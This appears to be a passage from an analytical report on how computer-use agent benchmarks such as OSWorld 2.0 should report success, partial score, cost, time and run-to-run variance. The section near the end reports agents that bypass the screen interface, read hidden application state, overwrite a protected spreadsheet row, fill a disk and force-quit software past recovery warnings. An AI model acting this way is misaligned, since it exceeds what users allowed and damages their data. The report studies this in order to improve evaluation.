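Even the stable units vary between runs, since an agent that takes a wrong turn makes more calls. Token counts are also not quite comparable across models, because companies divide text and images into tokens differently. A 10% difference in tokens between a Claude model and a GPT model therefore means little, but a sixfold difference is clearly meaningful.

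A paper can keep its costs comparable after a price change by reporting separate token totals for output, uncached input and cached input, which the provider charges at a different rate. Readers can then recalculate the cost at any later price.

Time is the measure closest to what a user experiences, but it's the hardest to compare. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports latency simulations on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in about half the time, which matters more to a user than a lower call count would.

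The two times alone don't show whether Astra saved time by making fewer calls, writing less in each one or running faster. A simulation can remove chance delays such as a slow network, but its result depends on the speeds it assumes, which the announcement doesn't list. I would trust the comparison between these two models from one company more than a comparison of the 40 minutes with another company's measured time.

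OpenAI also sells a faster mode for Astra, with up to twice the speed at twice the price. A customer could switch to it and still use the same number of calls and tokens, so neither count would show the difference in speed or price. A benchmark that reports time or money for Astra therefore has to state which mode it used.

### When a call count is informative

Call counts work well for comparing versions of one agent. *MobiBench* provides a good test. With GPT-4.1, the best version of the agent made two calls per step, one to choose the action and one to summarise what happened. Im and colleagues then added a call that reviewed each proposed action before the agent carried it out. Going from two calls to three is an increase of 50%, and the cost per task also rose by 50%, from $0.156 to $0.233. (The agent makes some further calls to revise rejected actions, so the match isn't quite exact.)

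The extra calls lowered this agent's success rate from 42.7% to 38.2%, because the review led it to correct 80 wrong actions but spoil 127 right ones. Here a developer can roughly estimate the cost of the review from the call count, and can tell from the lower success rate that the review isn't worth the money.

The call count tracked cost because GPT-4.1 handled every call and the prompts were of similar length. If either condition changes, the count no longer tracks cost. When Im and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4.1 Mini for the summaries, the agent made as many calls and performed about as well, but its cost fell by 52%. Longer prompts can also raise the cost without adding calls, as happens with the growing histories of Agent S2 and GTA1. For agents built on different models, I would use the call count only to explain a difference in cost or delay, not to measure it.

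The count also has to cover every call the agent needs, including calls in failed runs and repeated calls after an invalid answer. Calls to small models should appear in a separate column. Preparation such as GraphPilot's should appear as a one-time total, with the number of tasks that share it.

Calls that only serve the benchmark belong in a separate total, because a user would never pay for them. They can cost more than the task itself. Judging one run on OSWorld-Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort costs about $0.82, while running the task with Luna costs $0.51.

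## Reporting success, progress and cost together

Anyone choosing an agent has to weigh success, partial progress and cost against one another. Benchmark developers can combine these measures into one weighted number, list them side by side in a table for readers to weigh, or plot score against cost and mark the agents that no other agent beats on both. OSWorld 2.0 is a good test of these approaches because several organisations report its results in different ways.

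### One weighted number

A composite score multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. Cost first has to go onto a scale where higher is better, for example

cost score = 100 × (1 − cost per task / $80),

where $80 is a ceiling a little above the most expensive agent. The table applies this formula and four invented sets of weights to results from *OSWorld 2.0*. Both Opus models batch their actions, and bold marks the winner.

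| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20.6% | 18.2% | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Partial score | 54.8% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 22.3% |
| Cost per task | $72.40 | $33.60 | $25.50 | $2.40 |
| Cost score | 9.5 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 97.0 |
| Success 60%, partial 40%, cost 0% | **34.3** | 30.5 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Success 60%, partial 30%, cost 10% | 29.8 | **31.4** | 29.5 | 19.2 |
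| Success 50%, partial 20%, cost 30% | 24.1 | 36.3 | **36.8** | 35.9 |
| Success 40%, partial 20%, cost 40% | 23.0 | 40.3 | 42.3 | **45.1** |

Each agent wins once, including MiniMax M3, which finished only five of the 108 tasks.

The cost ceiling matters as much as the weights. Raising it from $80 to $200 while keeping the weights at 50%, 20% and 30% puts Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 (43.8 to 42.6) and moves MiniMax M3 from a close third to last. Finished tasks also count towards both the success rate and the partial score, so they affect the total more than the success-rate weight alone suggests.

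Weights are easier to defend when they come from someone's actual situation. Suppose a finished task is worth *V* dollars to a company and an unfinished one is worth nothing. The average gain per task is then

*V* × success rate − cost per task.

With the figures above, no agent is worth running if *V* is below about $52. MiniMax M3 gives the largest gain when *V* is between about $52 and $230, Opus 4.7 from there to about $1,600, and Opus 4.8 above that. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so few companies would value a completed task at $1,600.

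The formula assumes that a failed run does no harm, which is wrong if the agent submits an expense claim with errors. If each failure costs the company *D* dollars, the agents rank as they would if a success were worth *V* + *D*. Higher failure costs therefore justify paying more for a reliable agent.

### Score plotted against cost

Plotting accuracy against cost avoids having to choose weights for them. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues recommend such a plot and argue that evaluations should control for cost. An agent can often raise its accuracy by calling a model repeatedly, so a ranking by accuracy alone rewards spending. They suggest looking at the plot's *Pareto frontier*, which leaves out an agent if another is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures.

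The table applies this test to the main OSWorld 2.0 results at 500 steps and to the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium thinking from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

| Agent | Cost per task | Success | On the success frontier? | Partial score | On the partial-score frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | Yes | 22.3% | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium thinking | $14.40 | 9.3% | Yes | 33.9% | Yes |
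| Sonnet 4.6, maximum thinking | $22.30 | 8.3% | No | 41.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | Yes | 49.5% | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, batched | $33.60 | 18.2% | Yes | 48.9% | No |
| Opus 4.8, batched | $72.40 | 20.6% | Yes | 54.8% | Yes |

The other four agents in the paper's main results (Kimi 2.6, Qwen 3.7-Plus and the two Opus models without batching) are on neither frontier. Opus 4.7 is a sensible choice for someone who needs finished tasks, but GPT-5.5 is better for someone who only wants progress, because it gets slightly further for less money.

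GPT-5.5 is on the success frontier, but it never gave the largest gain in the calculation with *V*. A company could send a random 74% of its tasks to Opus 4.7 and the rest to MiniMax M3. That would cost the same as using GPT-5.5 and finish about 14.7% of the tasks instead of 13.0%. The frontier can therefore be used to rule out some models, but not to choose among the rest. A difference as small as 1.7 percentage points may also be noise.

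Yuan and colleagues cite Kapoor and colleagues and plot their own results against output tokens and steps. The frontier depends on the unit. When the unit is steps, only GPT-5.5 and batched Opus 4.8 remain on the frontier, because batching gives Opus 4.8 one of the shortest runs as well as the highest success rate.

Steel.dev lists Sai, a newer agent from the company Simular, with 28.25% success and a partial score of 73.0% at $15.70 per task. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, Sai beats every more expensive agent in the table, and only MiniMax M3 and Sonnet 4.6 with medium thinking stay on the frontier with it. However, Simular reported the result itself, and the listing doesn't give the benchmark release.

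No such plot is possible for most of Sai's rivals. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has a cost column, as Kapoor and colleagues would want, but in early December 2026 the column was empty for the top 17 entries at 500 steps, whose costs a buyer would most want to know.

### Who reports what on OSWorld 2.0

A table of separate numbers keeps all the information and lets each reader apply their own weights, but publishers rarely print the whole table.

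| Publisher | Success | Partial score | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Main measure | Yes | Dollars, output tokens, steps and actions |
| Snorkel AI | Ranks by it | Yes | Dollars, for older runs |
| Epoch AI | Charts it | In the data download | Estimated dollars, in the data download |
| Steel.dev | In notes, where known | Ranks by it | Dollars or minutes, in some notes |
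| Yutori | No | Ranks by it | No |
| OpenAI, launching GPT-6 Astra | No | Yes | Minutes, for two models |

The choice of metric can change which agent ranks higher. In Steel.dev's listing, Sai leads Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score, 73.0% to 66.9%, but trails it on success rate, 28.25% to 32.0%, a gap of about four tasks. The companies reported these figures themselves. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists higher scores for Muse Spark 1.3, at 39.25% success and 69.56% partial score, which would widen its lead on success but still leave Sai ahead on partial score.

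In early December, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. The closest substitute is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, about a third of which rely mainly on graphical software. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI says Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on that benchmark, at 5% of the cost.

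Giving score and cost together is the right practice, but these two numbers need explaining. The Fable 5.2 result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. Snorkel AI's website gives pass rates of 47.5% and 46.9% on version 1.1 of the exam, a lead of only 0.6 points.

The cost difference is more surprising, because the two models have the same list price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The twentyfold difference must come from how many tokens each model used or from the charges for cached input. A buyer can't tell which from the percentage alone. Someone whose tasks reuse little cached text might see a very different saving.

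### Comparisons that don't hold

The simplest error is to mix two measures in one column. In July 2026, the comparison site BenchLM listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 20.6%. Sol's figure was a partial score and Opus 4.8's was a success rate, so the apparent threefold gap was misleading.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 62.6% (partial) | 20.6% (success) | 42.0 points |
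| Partial score | 62.6% | 54.8% | 7.8 points |
| Success | 27.3% | 20.6% | 6.7 points |

Sol's success rate comes from a separate run by Snorkel AI because OpenAI didn't publish one at launch. Sol leads on either measure, but its lead is less than a fifth of the gap shown in the list.

Two partial scores can also be incomparable. Claude Opus 5 has at least four on this benchmark.

| Source | Partial score | Success | Conditions |
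|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as listed by Steel.dev | 70.6% | not listed | Average of five runs, with Opus 4.8 as the judge model |
| OpenAI's launch table | 70.2% | not listed | Only tasks that work offline, reproduced by the benchmark's authors |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | 68.3% | 31.4% | Maximum effort, batched |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | 77.7% | 44.3% | Maximum effort, batched |

The two Snorkel AI entries have the same labels but differ by more than nine points, and the leaderboard doesn't show why. One possible reason is that they were run on different releases of the benchmark. The releases of 24 June and 8 August 2026 differ in both tasks and grading, so an agent's score can change between them even if the agent stays the same.

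The number of tasks may differ too. Snorkel AI reports 44.33%, which a single run of all 108 tasks cannot produce, since 47 successes give 43.52% and 48 give 44.44%. Some tasks may have dropped out, as 43 successes in 97 tasks would give 44.33%. If so, counting the 11 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to 39.8%. The entry might instead combine several incomplete runs, and a published task count would settle the question.

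The original OSWorld has a milder version of this problem, because Xie and colleagues accept results with or without the eight Google Drive tasks. An agent that completes 300 of the other 361 tasks but none of those eight scores 81.3% on all 369 tasks and 83.1% on the 361, and either score is valid to report.

The offline set in OpenAI's table is a larger departure, because its tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. For example, if 90 of the 108 tasks work offline, and an agent averages 72% on those and 50% on the other 18, its score on the whole benchmark is (90 × 72 + 18 × 50) / 108 = 68.3%, almost four points below its offline score. The real difference may be small, since Opus 5 scored 70.2% offline and 70.6% on Anthropic's runs, but those runs also differed in other ways, and another model could do poorly on the tasks that the offline set omits.

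Claude Fable 5.1 tops Steel.dev's list at 77.9%, five points above GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's system card states that the run used modified tasks and grading. OpenAI's launch table gives no score for Fable 5.1 and notes that the Claude scores it does list use the official settings. The omission is fair, but a reader who sees only that table could conclude that GPT-6 Astra leads the field. The published scores don't show which of the two models is better.

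Using a different judge model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 instead of Sonnet 4.6, is usually a smaller problem for partial scores. Little of the total credit depends on judge models, so a judge that passed five percentage points more of its checks would raise the partial score by only about 0.6 points.

Selecting runs is another way to raise a score. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs on the offline set, while Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 is the average of five. The best of several runs is nearly always above the average, so Gemini's typical score is probably lower than 69.2%. "Best of three" can also mean that a task counts as finished if any of three attempts succeeds, which can raise the score much more. With independent attempts, an agent that has a 30% chance of passing each task would have an expected score of 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. Google's note describes single-attempt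 runs, which suggests that 69.2% is the highest of three overall scores.

### How far a score can move by chance

How much the best of three flatters an agent depends on how much its results vary. Suppose an agent always passes 20 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, always fails 60, and passes each of the remaining 28 half the time. It finishes 34 tasks on average, or 31.5%. The standard deviation from run to run is

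√(28 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.6 tasks, or about 2.4 percentage points.

Taking the best of three such runs adds about two points on average. If two equally good agents each run once, their success rates will differ by up to about 6.8 points 95% of the time. Muse Spark 1.3's 3.75-point lead over Sai is well within that range. With five runs per agent, the range shrinks to about three points, and a 3.75-point lead would be reasonable evidence that one agent is better on these tasks.

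It is harder to establish whether one agent is better than another on other tasks. If the 108 tasks are a random sample of similar office work, the standard error of a 31.5% success rate from one run is √(0.315 × 0.685 / 108) = 4.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is almost nine points either way. Five runs reduce the standard error only to 3.9 points, because they repeat the same tasks. Only more tasks would reduce it much further. Comparing two agents task by task also helps, since a hard task tends to lower both scores, but it requires published results for every task.

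Some publishers already report this uncertainty. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also covers APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work across several applications. It gives scores of 49.6% ± 3.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 45.0% ± 4.1 for Claude Fable 5 and 42.5% ± 4.0 for Opus 4.8. It also reports that Fable 5 averaged 22.6 steps and Gemini 59.4. These figures show that the order of the two Claude models is uncertain and that Gemini took far more steps than Fable 5 to reach its higher score.

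Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results has columns for the number of runs and the standard deviation, but its first row shows one run and a deviation of 0.0. The deviation should be left blank, because 0.0 looks like perfect consistency and a single run can't measure consistency.

### What progress, limits and cost all miss

An agent can score well on every measure described so far and still work in a way its user would object to. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Opus 4.7 for each task. In about 33% of tasks, the agents bypassed the interface a user would see. In about 14%, they extracted hidden application state, for instance by reading an application's internal data through the browser's programming functions.

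Agents that take shortcuts of this kind often look more efficient, because reading a hundred records from an application's data takes fewer steps and tokens than scrolling through them on screen. Users may welcome this, and one of the benchmark's tasks can be finished equally well through the menus or by editing the underlying data. But the interface sometimes contains rules that are missing from the data. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

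A benchmark meant to measure how well agents use a screen should report the share of successes in which the agent used the screen. This share matters less if the benchmark is meant to measure only whether the work gets finished, provided that it also checks for damage.

Agents also caused damage in these runs without taking shortcuts. One noticed that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway, and filled the disk. Another repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. OSWorld 2.0's separate safety checks cover only some tasks and, as with the leaked access key, don't affect the success rate. Where such checks exist, it would take almost no extra work to publish a second success rate limited to runs without a detected side effect.

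Cost and success rate are also poor measures of whether an agent stops to ask the user when it should. *MobileWorld* tests this on phones with 45 tasks that omit a necessary detail. In one, the user wants to email Kevin, but his address isn't in the instruction or anywhere on the phone. The agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that has been given the address.

To score the questions, Kong and colleagues give a task 1/*c* if the agent succeeds after asking *c* questions, and 0 if it fails or never asks. They divide the sum of these scores by 45 plus the number of other tasks in which the agent asked a question it didn't need. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of the tasks after one question and in 10 after two, and asks needless questions in five other tasks. Its score is (20 × 1 + 10 × ½) / (45 + 5) = 0.50.

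The table shows results for four models from late 2025.

| Model | Success on the 45 tasks | Questions per task | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.4% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 32.4% | 1.22 | 0.13 |

Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS succeeded more often than Gemini 3 Pro, but it asked more than three times as many questions and had a lower question score. A user who dislikes interruptions might still prefer Gemini.

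The formula is only a rough guide to whether a question was useful, because it depends on just the number of questions and the final result. An agent that asks for Kevin's address and then mistypes it scores zero, even though it asked the right question. If a task lacks both an address and a date, asking for them together scores twice as high as asking separately. A judge model could assess whether the answer to each question was necessary and unavailable elsewhere, but this would introduce the judging errors described earlier.

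OSWorld 2.0 also has a simulated user, but only six of its tasks test whether an agent knows when to ask the user. Opus 4.7 has a partial score of 52.0% on those tasks and GPT-5.5 has 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to show that Opus 4.7 is better at judging when to ask.

### A minimum report

No single figure can replace the separate measures, but a complete set fits into ten rows. All ten should describe the same agent in the same setting. A summary that combined Sonnet 4.6's success rate and cost at medium thinking with its higher partial score at maximum thinking would report a set of results that no single setting produced. OpenAI's launch table gives the maximum score "at any effort", so any cost or time printed beside such a score must come from the setting that produced it.

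The right-hand column shows how much of the set appears in the main results of *OSWorld 2.0* for batched Claude Opus 4.8.

| Item | What to state | Claude Opus 4.8, batched |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of tasks finished, and the number of tasks | 20.6% of 108 |
| Partial score | The score and the rule for giving credit | 54.8%, from weighted checkpoints on the final state |
| Budget | The limit, what happens to a run that reaches it, and how many runs do | 500 steps, after which the evaluator scores what is there; number of such runs not listed |
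| Steps | Average over all runs, with actions if the agent batches them | 103 steps, 482 actions |
| Model calls | Every call, with small models and the benchmark's own calls listed separately | About 103 by the agent; others not listed |
| Tokens | Output, uncached input and cached input | 224,000 output; input not listed |
| Price | Cost per task, and the date of the price list | About $72; date not listed |
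| Time | Minutes per task, and any faster mode or added pauses | Three-second pause after each action; total not listed |
| Runs | How many, whether the score is an average or the best, and the spread | Not listed |
| Release | Version, any subset, the judge model and any changes to tasks or grading | v2026.06.24, all tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
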